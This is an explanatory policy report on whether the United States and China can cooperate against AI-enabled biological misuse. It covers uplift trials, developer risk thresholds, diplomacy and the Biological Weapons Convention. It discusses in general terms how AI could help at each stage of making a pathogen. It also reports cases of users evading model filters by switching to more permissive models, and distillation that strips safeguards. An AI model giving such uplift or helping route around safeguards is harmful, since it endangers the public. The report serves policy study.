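# Cooperation between rival states on AI-enabled biological misuse

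## How AI could aid biological misuse, and what cooperation would mean

AI-enabled biological misuse is the use of AI to help plan, design, make or spread a harmful biological agent, such as a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. Concern grew as chatbots began to answer specialist biology questions and laboratories learned to build genetic material, and some whole viruses, from a written sequence. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses; for example, a vaccine developer and a would-be attacker may need much of the same knowledge.

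The main concern is non-state actors, meaning people or groups, such as terrorist cells, that do not act for a government. They have seldom used biological agents, but the Rajneeshee sect carried out a biological attack in Oregon in 1984, and letters containing anthrax went through the US postal system in 2001. The United States and China compete over trade, military power and AI itself, but an outbreak started by a third party could hurt both. The question is whether they can cooperate on this limited problem while they remain rivals.

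### From an idea to a usable pathogen

A person who set out to cause an outbreak would first have to choose an agent and work out what the project requires. If the agent is to be built or altered, someone has to design its genetic sequence. The attacker then has to obtain the organism or its DNA, along with equipment and supplies, and do laboratory work that often fails even for trained people. Finally, the attacker has to store the agent, move it and release it in a form that infects people. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so AI help matters most at the stage that would otherwise have stopped the person.

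Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly from text. They can summarise literature, explain a method and suggest why an experiment went wrong, so they are most likely to help with planning and with advice during laboratory work. Biological design tools are AI models that are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. They could help at the design stage, but users have traditionally needed training to run them and judge their output. AI agents, which are LLMs that operate software and carry out long tasks on their own, may reduce the need for that training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent combined with biological tools may have abilities that do not appear when developers test either one alone.

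Neither kind of AI helps much with the last stage, which is storing, transporting and delivering the agent. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, summarise a workshop on the subject at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. Participants reasoned that a usable weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small groups to make, and thought that new technology could help with the skills this stage requires but could not replace them.

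### What trials of uplift have found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person performs a task with AI help than with other resources, such as the internet alone. For a while the main evidence came from written tests. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score shows that a model can answer such questions, but not whether a beginner could turn the answers into working experiments. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes "knowledge-based" uplift from "real" uplift in the laboratory, where people also need tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice.

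The largest test of the second kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using LLMs. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. The team gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group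 had produced the samples.

The team decided in advance that its main measure would be whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other measures, however, favored the LLM group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the LLM group had got that far. They pooled the results in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that LLM access raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range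 from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish the central tasks. They later calculated that, with so few finishers in either group, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the headline figure.

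The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants were not allowed to study outside the four-hour sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. They also varied widely in how they used the models. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

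A later analysis of the transcripts casts doubt on a reassuring reading of that last detail, in which hands-on skill is the barrier and better chatbots will not remove it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this analysis by the biosecurity research group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It focused on the DNA-assembly task, particularly a decision that participants could make at a computer before touching any equipment. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Since only 12 succeeded, it seemed that most had failed at the hands-on work.

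Laboratory notebooks were evidence against this. Many participants had requested correct and incorrect materials together and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate is 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% if the denominator is 56. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

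The 41% is a rough upper bound, because people who planned correctly may have been more careful workers anyway, and nobody knows how the others would have done with a sound plan. Still, the reanalysis attributes part of the failure to the software rather than to participants' lab skills, and the software has improved since. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what a novice could do with those of late 2026, or with an agent that runs biological tools. It also left out people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices do, because they can ask sharper questions and notice wrong answers. The same review cites a 2026 experiment on eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with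 the internet alone. On present evidence, uplift is much larger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work.

More recent evidence on novices is limited. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concludes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial is a weak basis for ruling out uplift because it had a small sample with a significant outlier, covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

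### Where developers draw the line

AI companies cannot wait for such trials before every model release, so they set thresholds and judge from tests and expert opinion whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain an existing type of catastrophic weapon and deploy it. The second threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

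According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's assessments, Anthropic judged that its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk that remained with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible". In its June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

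The "likely crossed" judgment need not conflict with a trial in which novices gained little, because the two concern different generations of model and rest on different kinds of evidence. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, the company says that tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for current models, and it describes its stronger safeguards as a precaution. Nobody has observed novices building a weapon, so the CB-1 judgment is likewise best read as meaning that Anthropic could not rule the danger out.

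### The documented cases

The September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude, Anthropic's model, for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, here easier transmission and escape from immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell access to Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models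 for requests that Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning studies of how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company rates their help as mostly clerical. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. The filters hardly intervened in these cases because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons.

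Even Anthropic is unsure how to interpret the cases. It describes the people as working scientists, does not claim that they meant harm, and withholds their countries and institutions. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, and the company competes with foreign developers and has its own reasons to keep them off its service.

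These cases are awkward for cooperation mainly because several of the researchers worked on state-supported programmes or at state-linked laboratories, and none of the five resembles a terrorist cell. The nearest thing to a lone attacker in the public record is a user who, Google reported, tried to produce a guide to developing a bioweapon. Nathan Paxton mentions the incident in *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit.

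One reason the Livermore participants gave for the scarcity of biological attacks is that terrorists with political goals want attacks that are immediately visible and easy to attribute to their group, and disease outbreaks are usually neither. Apocalyptic sects might not care about credit, but they are few and small. Yet Buchanan and colleagues concede in their summary that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation" and that technical barriers "seem low", which is hard to reconcile with the panel's view that weaponisation is too complex for small groups. AI could weaken the skill barrier if that barrier has helped keep attacks rare, but it would change much less if motive explains nearly all of the scarcity.

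### Why the United States and China matter most

Most of the leading AI models come from companies in these two countries, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in one and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in the other. A determined user can switch between them, as the chikungunya case showed. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to run or alter, and no company can later withdraw access. Reflection compared Beam with a Chinese model to find out what risk Beam would add to what people could already get. Under that method, a model released in one country changes what developers in the other can call safe.

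Anthropic's report accuses several Chinese developers of large-scale covert distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, and attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic, a model trained this way can acquire dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, but it does not acquire the original's safeguards. The figures are Anthropic's own, but other American developers have reported similar attempts. OpenAI has drawn attention to them since early 2025, and Google published an account of the threat in 2026. The dispute therefore concerns both commerce and safety, and is separate from the differences between the safeguards that American and Chinese developers use.

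The physical side of the problem is also concentrated in the two countries. Both have companies that make DNA to order, and a customer turned away by a careful supplier in one country can try a less careful one in the other. Both also have large biotechnology industries, with equipment and trained people. The Livermore participants saw strong capacities in both countries but thought only China had a strategy for using them. Some feared that China was already pulling ahead in the technologies that speed up vaccines and other defences. Biology is therefore part of the competition too, and officials on either side may hesitate to share methods that the other's industry or army could use.

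### Three tracks of diplomacy

Governments and experts can discuss these matters in three settings, which diplomats number by how official they are. In Track I, governments talk to each other. The AI dialogue that the US and China announced in September 2026 (the SI Dialogue) is an example. Only Track I can produce commitments that bind a state, but whatever an official says there counts as the government's position, so participants speak carefully and a political dispute can halt the talks.

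Track II meetings include only private experts, such as scientists, retired officials and staff of research institutes. They can try out ideas that no government has approved, and they can keep meeting when official relations are bad. They cannot make promises for a government, and any paper they agree on has no effect until someone in office takes it up. In Track 1.5 meetings, serving officials join the private experts, usually in a personal capacity. The experts can speak directly to the officials, who can listen without committing themselves. The unofficial tracks are also useful for biosecurity because virologists, DNA suppliers and AI companies outside government have much of the relevant knowledge.

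### What "narrow" means

Cooperation on AI-enabled biological misuse would be narrow. It would cover only the help that AI gives to people who want to cause biological harm, and it would target non-state actors, whom neither government wants to see succeed. Each side would take on only obligations that it could meet largely on its own territory and under its own law. A state might require DNA suppliers to check their orders, for instance, or have AI developers test models for biological misuse before release, or warn the other side about a specific threat. None of these steps would require a government to open a military laboratory or hand over a model's parameters.

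Narrow cooperation against terrorists is separate from banning state weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 already prohibits state weapons, but it has no inspection system, and the two powers distrust each other's compliance. Drawing on public US government assessments, participants at Livermore assumed that China almost certainly has the capability to develop biological weapons, but thought it unclear whether it holds any stockpile. Some doubted how serious the threat was because so little evidence is public. Participants also described Chinese and Russian claims about American biological warfare activities as disinformation. Narrow cooperation would not resolve these disputes. Its advocates need only show that two states can act against terrorists while remaining suspicious of each other's laboratories.

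Narrow cooperation also excludes general limits on AI, such as a cap on model size, a pause in training or an agreement about who may buy advanced chips. Such limits would affect the economic and military competition at the core of the rivalry. A rule about biological misuse could leave both countries free to build more powerful systems, as long as those systems do not help people make pathogens.

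The boundaries are less firm in practice than the definition suggests. Paxton points out that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, and he draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. China may see American efforts to keep it from advanced AI as threatening, even if the United States considers them defensive and says their purpose is safety. The Anthropic cases raise the same difficulty more concretely. If a company in either country flagged a virologist at a state institute in the other, the two governments would have to decide whether the case involved a criminal, a vaccine project or a weapons programme, and a narrow agreement would cover only the criminal.

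## The argument for starting with a narrow subject

Before the first official US–China talks on AI in May 2024, Heslop and Keep, in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, urged the two governments to begin with AI systems that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, since neither wants terrorist groups to have them. Other writers have extended the case since. Taken together, they hold that rivals should start with a subject that meets five conditions:

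1. Both states fear the same third party.
2. Each state gains from acting, even if the other does nothing.
3. Neither gives up a military advantage.
4. Each can see whether the other complies, without intrusive inspection.
5. The two can keep the subject apart from their other disputes.

Biological misuse meets some of these conditions better than others, and the answer often depends on which safeguard the two states are discussing.

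### A common enemy

Even people who expect little from talks with Beijing accept that a terrorist with a pathogen could harm both countries. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, accepts this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar language about the May 2026 summit in Beijing, saying the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a 2026 Brookings Institution commentary).

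Documents written for domestic readers are better evidence than summit statements, because governments have less reason to be polite in them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 such documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other authors. It found "quite strong overlap" on the risk that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though the Chinese documents mentioned this risk less often. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee included the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a draft safety standard, but removed it from a later draft.

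The two sides also classified the danger differently. When a Chinese state-linked institute tested models, it treated information on hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with uplift, or how much a model helps someone create a weapon. A model could pass a test for forbidden text and still greatly help someone who phrases each request innocently, so two governments could both report testing for biological risk but be testing for different things.

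Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024. Since then, President Trump has rescinded the Biden order, and China's updated AI safety framework of September 2025 has warned that AI could lower the barriers to biological weapons and that open-weight models make misuse spread more easily. The shared fear is therefore better documented now than it was in 2024, but the documents cannot show how much either government would give up because of it. McGuire thinks that China's main worry about AI is falling further behind the United States, and that it worries much less about terrorists.

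### Acting alone or waiting for the other side

The kind of cooperation a state needs depends on how much it would have to give up. An article on DNA screening in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, distinguishes two kinds. In contingent cooperation, each side acts only because the other does. Arms control is the usual example, since a state that limits itself while its rival secretly cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each side takes steps it wants to take anyway and shows the other that it has taken them.

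The ChinaTalk article draws on Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects the most important decisions to be domestic ones, which each government makes for its own security regardless of what the other does.

A simple game shows when a state will act without waiting for the other. Suppose two states each decide whether to adopt a safeguard, such as a law that makes DNA suppliers check their orders. Each state gains 3 from its own safeguard. It also gains 2 from the other state's safeguard, because an outbreak that starts abroad can spread. The cost of adopting a safeguard covers spending, lost business and any advantage lost to the rival. The table gives one state's payoffs, using illustrative numbers; the other state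 faces the same choices.

| What the two states do | Cost of 2 | Cost of 4 | Weakest link, cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| This state acts, the other does not | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The other acts, this state does not | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the burden of acting is 2, a state that acts alone gets 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 0 if neither state acts. If both act, it gets 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, compared with 2 if only the other state acts. Acting leaves it better off by 1 in both cases, so it doesn't need a promise from its rival.

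Raising the cost to 4 reverses the choice. If the other state acts, a state gets 1 by acting too and 2 by holding back. If the other holds back, acting brings −1 and holding back brings 0. Each state therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1. With these numbers, this prisoner's dilemma arises whenever the cost lies between 3, the value of a state's own safeguard, and 5, the value of both safeguards together.

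Rivals can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly and each can catch the other cheating soon enough to respond. However, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of a possible US–China agreement to restrain AI development, finds that voluntary cooperation can hold only if monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the table that gain is 1, so an inspection system that cost each state 2 would make the agreement fail even if it worked perfectly.

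The last column is for cases in which one careless participant can undo everyone else's work. Two safeguards together are still worth 5 to each state, but one alone is worth only 1 to the state that adopts it and nothing to the other. Suppose a safeguard costs 2. If the other state acts, acting brings 3 and holding back brings 0, so neither state has a reason to cheat. But a state that acts alone loses 1, so each needs assurance that the other will act. A state should go ahead if it thinks the chance that the other will act is better than one in four. If the safeguard costs 4, that chance must be better than three in four.

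ChinaTalk presents DNA screening as the leading example of demonstrated cooperation. Its main reasons are that neither government wants a pandemic to start on its territory and that the checks cost little compared with a pandemic. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021, which China passed without waiting for an American law, supports the first reason. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the law already prohibits individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment, with fines of up to 10 million yuan.

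But the same ChinaTalk article warns that one poorly regulated supplier can become a loophole for everyone, which is the weakest-link problem. The truth probably lies between the first and last columns of the table. Acting alone has some value because some people will give up when a local supplier turns them away. But a determined attacker will look abroad, so one country's action is worth more if the other country acts too.

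When ChinaTalk published the article, neither country required all its DNA suppliers to screen orders, which counts against the view that acting alone is obviously in a state's interest. The game treats a state as one decision-maker, but in a real government the officials who would write a rule may be busy with other things. ChinaTalk says the Trump administration largely stopped focusing on biosecurity after it scrapped the previous screening framework.

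Safeguards on AI models would probably require states to give up more. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on that policy as a way to hold back Chinese companies. China could easily lose more by limiting open-weight releases than it would gain in its own safety, which would put the two countries in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing models before release would require them to give up much less. "AI-enabled biological misuse" thus covers several different games, and starting with the whole subject would mix easy ones with hard ones.

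### Secrets, inspection and other quarrels

A ban on selling pathogen DNA to unknown customers takes no weapon away from either army. Cooperation becomes militarily difficult when it involves sharing knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that tests of a model's CBRN abilities involve sensitive security information, which could leak to the other side. Writing a good test requires knowing which steps in making a weapon are hard, and a rival could learn from the questions.

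Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can come close to building it. He would share only methods that add much more safety than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgment. If technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likewise finds less risk in non-technical subjects, such as how to set danger thresholds or run a safety institute.

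The United States set a precedent for careful sharing in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A list of questions that a DNA supplier should ask a customer would meet the same conditions, but a detailed biological evaluation of a frontier model might not.

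A state can more easily show that it is complying with rules for private companies than with a ban on state weapons. It can publish its rules and report how many orders its suppliers check. A rival can then judge whether suppliers are applying the rules, although it cannot confirm every number. Inspectors looking for a secret weapons programme would have to enter laboratories, which is one reason the states in the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on inspections.

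Outside observation is a poor way to determine what a laboratory is for. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026), James Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. He also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to indicate weapons production. In a 2024 collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Clarisse Bertherat and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to slow biological arms racing.

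This limitation matters less for demonstrated cooperation. If China checks DNA orders because it fears an outbreak, the United States loses little by not knowing exactly how many it checks. The limitation matters a good deal in the weakest-link case, because reported totals don't show whether a single supplier is ignoring the rules.

Keeping the subject separate from other disputes is the hardest condition to meet. *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, another 2026 ChinaTalk article, by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now working on AI safety, gives two examples. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended unrelated military, law-enforcement and climate talks. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

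A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (2026) argues that mutual distrust over COVID-19 also complicates any discussion of AI misuse. A biological subject that looks technical to scientists can remind officials on both sides of years of accusations about where the pandemic began. The commentary argues that military AI is the most tractable subject because both governments want to avoid an unintended war.

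### A panel of thirteen experts

Kimmel also asked thirteen people with experience of US–China talks what they thought could work. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other six came from AI safety work and Track II talks. They scored twelve possible subjects for a government dialogue on AI safety, some taken from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues. Each subject received a score from 1 to 5 for "value", its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI, and another for "feasibility", the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on it, given all the ways such talks fail.

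Four subjects led on the combined scores:

- the risk that current or near-future models could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Biological misuse clearly falls under the second and partly under the first and third. Kimmel explains that the two sides can discuss these threats in technical terms and that their interests generally align.

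The former officials were much less hopeful than that ranking suggests. They put only two subjects above 50% for feasibility, and neither was biological. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and the other was the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group rated nearly every subject more feasible than the former officials did, and also saw the subjects as more urgent.

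A combined score can hide this disagreement, because a subject that everyone considers vital may rank near the top even if experienced negotiators expect it to fail. The panel was also very small, Kimmel recruited it from professional contacts and their referrals, and the officials had all served the same side. Still, the former officials' doubts deserve weight because, unlike most of the AI specialists, they have watched talks break down. The officials' scores suggest that biology is a better subject than most of the alternatives, but that progress is less likely than not.

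### Objections and replies

Lewis rejects the premise that rival states share a fear of AI. In his account, leaders in Washington and Moscow reached the Cold War agreements because they remembered the Second World War and had seen, in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, how close they had come to another. Today's leaders have had no comparable experience to make them fear AI. China has expressed concern, but in his view it believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. Like the Livermore participants, he doubts that AI makes biological weapons easier to deploy.

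Lewis also suspects that Beijing might negotiate to slow American progress. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and left out its own. An AI rule could work the same way if, for example, it bound companies that run closed models but exempted open-weight models. He would rather ask what is needed to supplement the existing agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

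Much of Lewis's argument is persuasive about formal agreements, which are its target, but it is weaker against demonstrated cooperation. If the United States requires DNA screening because it wants it, China cannot slow American AI by dragging out a meeting about it. The danger returns if Washington postpones its own rules until Beijing agrees to match them. Lewis's alternative also has problems. ChinaTalk advises against taking DNA screening to the Convention because that treaty's disputes over cheating and inspection would carry over to screening.

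The suspicion is also mutual. Kimmel notes a Chinese state-media article that accuses the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If each government regards safety talks as the other's trick, both have another reason to prefer measures they can get without trading concessions.

McGuire wants an agreement that limits dangerous models because he thinks talks without such limits would change little. He expects China to refuse one while it believes it can catch up. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and thinks much tighter export controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides and would fear being caught if it cheated. Until then, he would restrict any dialogue to safety. His evidence includes the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical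 experts to discuss shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

The disagreement with McGuire is largely about which safeguards matter most. China's reasons to stop a terrorist from buying DNA do not depend on the size of the American lead, so progress on that safeguard need not wait for his pressure campaign. But if open-weight models are the largest gap and measures that require little sacrifice leave it open, then McGuire is right that the important step requires a substantial sacrifice. His remedy could also backfire. If China felt far behind, it might accept limits, as he predicts, or it might take greater risks to catch up.

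Nathan Paxton's commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a reason to fear the second outcome. He argues that a state's interest in biological weapons follows from its wider strategy and can change when its position does. If China feels threatened by its exclusion from advanced AI, it may also reconsider what the United States intends to do with biology. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for this kind of spiral, in which each side's defensive steps alarm the other. An agreement about terrorists would not address this problem, which might be the larger one.

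Paxton wants the two presidents to begin work on the subject, and his argument matters mainly for what they should say. Rules for private DNA customers reveal almost nothing about a military laboratory, so officials who want to calm fears about state weapons would have to address those fears directly. Doing so would bring back the disputes that the narrow subject was meant to avoid.

MacCarthy and Schonander think even a narrow negotiation is too ambitious for now. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce specific risks, with no concessions on either side. Chip exports, access to American models and China's open-source policy would stay off the agenda. Limits on releasing models might come up later, once regular contact had restored some trust. In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks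 a Priority* (2026), they suggested that the two countries compare ways of "red teaming" models for biological and chemical misuse, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

This approach makes it politically easier to meet, and it fits Sheehan's parallel approach. Sheehan thinks a dialogue can also show whether the other side understands a danger and has worked on it, even when nobody takes its promises on trust. But governments could exchange best practices for years without adopting any. Where a careless supplier in one country can undo the other's work, each side needs to know what the other has done, so they would have to report some results as well as exchange methods.

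People who want a broader agreement worry about how long a narrow start would take. Kimmel observes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue fills out a summit statement, makes each look responsible and can delay binding rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the worry some mathematical support. In its worked example, voluntary restraint on AI development remains possible through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it makes restraint impossible from the start. The exact months depend on assumed values, but a few years of biological talks could use up time that a wider agreement needs.

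That drawback matters only if a wider agreement is achievable. Kimmel thinks China would see proposals for a training pause as a covert way to contain it. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, though he concedes that parallel action might not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. Setting a date for the dialogue to review its progress would make stalling easier to notice, but it would not force anyone to move on.

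### Whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones

The best controlled evidence comes from a laboratory game with the weakest-link structure. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put people into fixed groups for twelve rounds. In each round, everyone chose whether to pay a set amount into a project that paid out only if the whole group contributed. For the first six rounds, some groups played at high stakes, some at low stakes, and some at stakes that rose in small steps. All the groups played the last six rounds at the same high stakes.

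By the final round, 61.1% of the groups that had moved up gradually were cooperating, compared with 33.3% of those that had jumped and 16.7% of those that had started high. Starting small helped, but much of the benefit depended on moving up gradually afterwards. The result gives little support for going straight from DNA screening to a joint pause in AI training.

The researchers then shuffled the players into new groups. People from the gradual groups were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at first, so confidence gained in one setting carried over to another, but they contributed less when their new partners let them down. Unlike these players, governments can hide what they do and have decades of history with each other.

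The record between real rivals is harder to interpret. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a generation of arms control followed. Lewis and McGuire credit the crisis, which could have produced all of these agreements, so the early ones may not have led to the later ones. Bucknall and colleagues give a clearer example, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams helped arms control agreements progress by working together on methods for verifying nuclear limits. However, both governments were already pursuing arms control, so the joint work advanced an existing aim.

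US–China talks on AI have shown little sign of widening on their own. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant result of otherwise modest talks. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it a model for later understandings, because each side stated a policy it already favoured and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. But the official AI dialogue did not build on it, and about two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the May 2026 agreement to resume. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found unknown software weaknesses. This new danger seems to have done more to revive the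 talks than the earlier success did, although a change of American president makes their effects hard to separate.

Ye and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson, in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Starting with the smaller stakes again worked best, but cooperation remained low in the high-stakes round. Ye and colleagues suspect the results differ because free riding benefits a player in a prisoner's dilemma and is impossible in the weakest-link game. If that holds for states, early success with DNA suppliers could help the two governments close the remaining gaps between their screening systems, where each mainly needs assurance about the other. It would help less with limits on open-weight models, where each could still gain by letting the other go first.

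## The Biological Weapons Convention and the failure to agree on inspections

Rival states promised to give up their own biological weapons long before anyone proposed that they work together against terrorists using AI. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain led the negotiations, China joined in 1984, and almost every country now belongs. Its members have never agreed on how to check each other's compliance.

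### What the treaty bans and what it leaves out

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The treaty has no list of banned organisms, so legality depends on purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government may not keep it for an attack. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the rule extends the ban to agents that nobody has yet discovered, so the treaty needs no new article to cover a virus designed with AI.

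Other articles require members to destroy their stocks, not to help anyone else obtain such weapons, and to prohibit and prevent them on their own territory. The last duty, in Article IV, already covers terrorists. Article X provides for the exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, which many poorer members see as their reward for joining.

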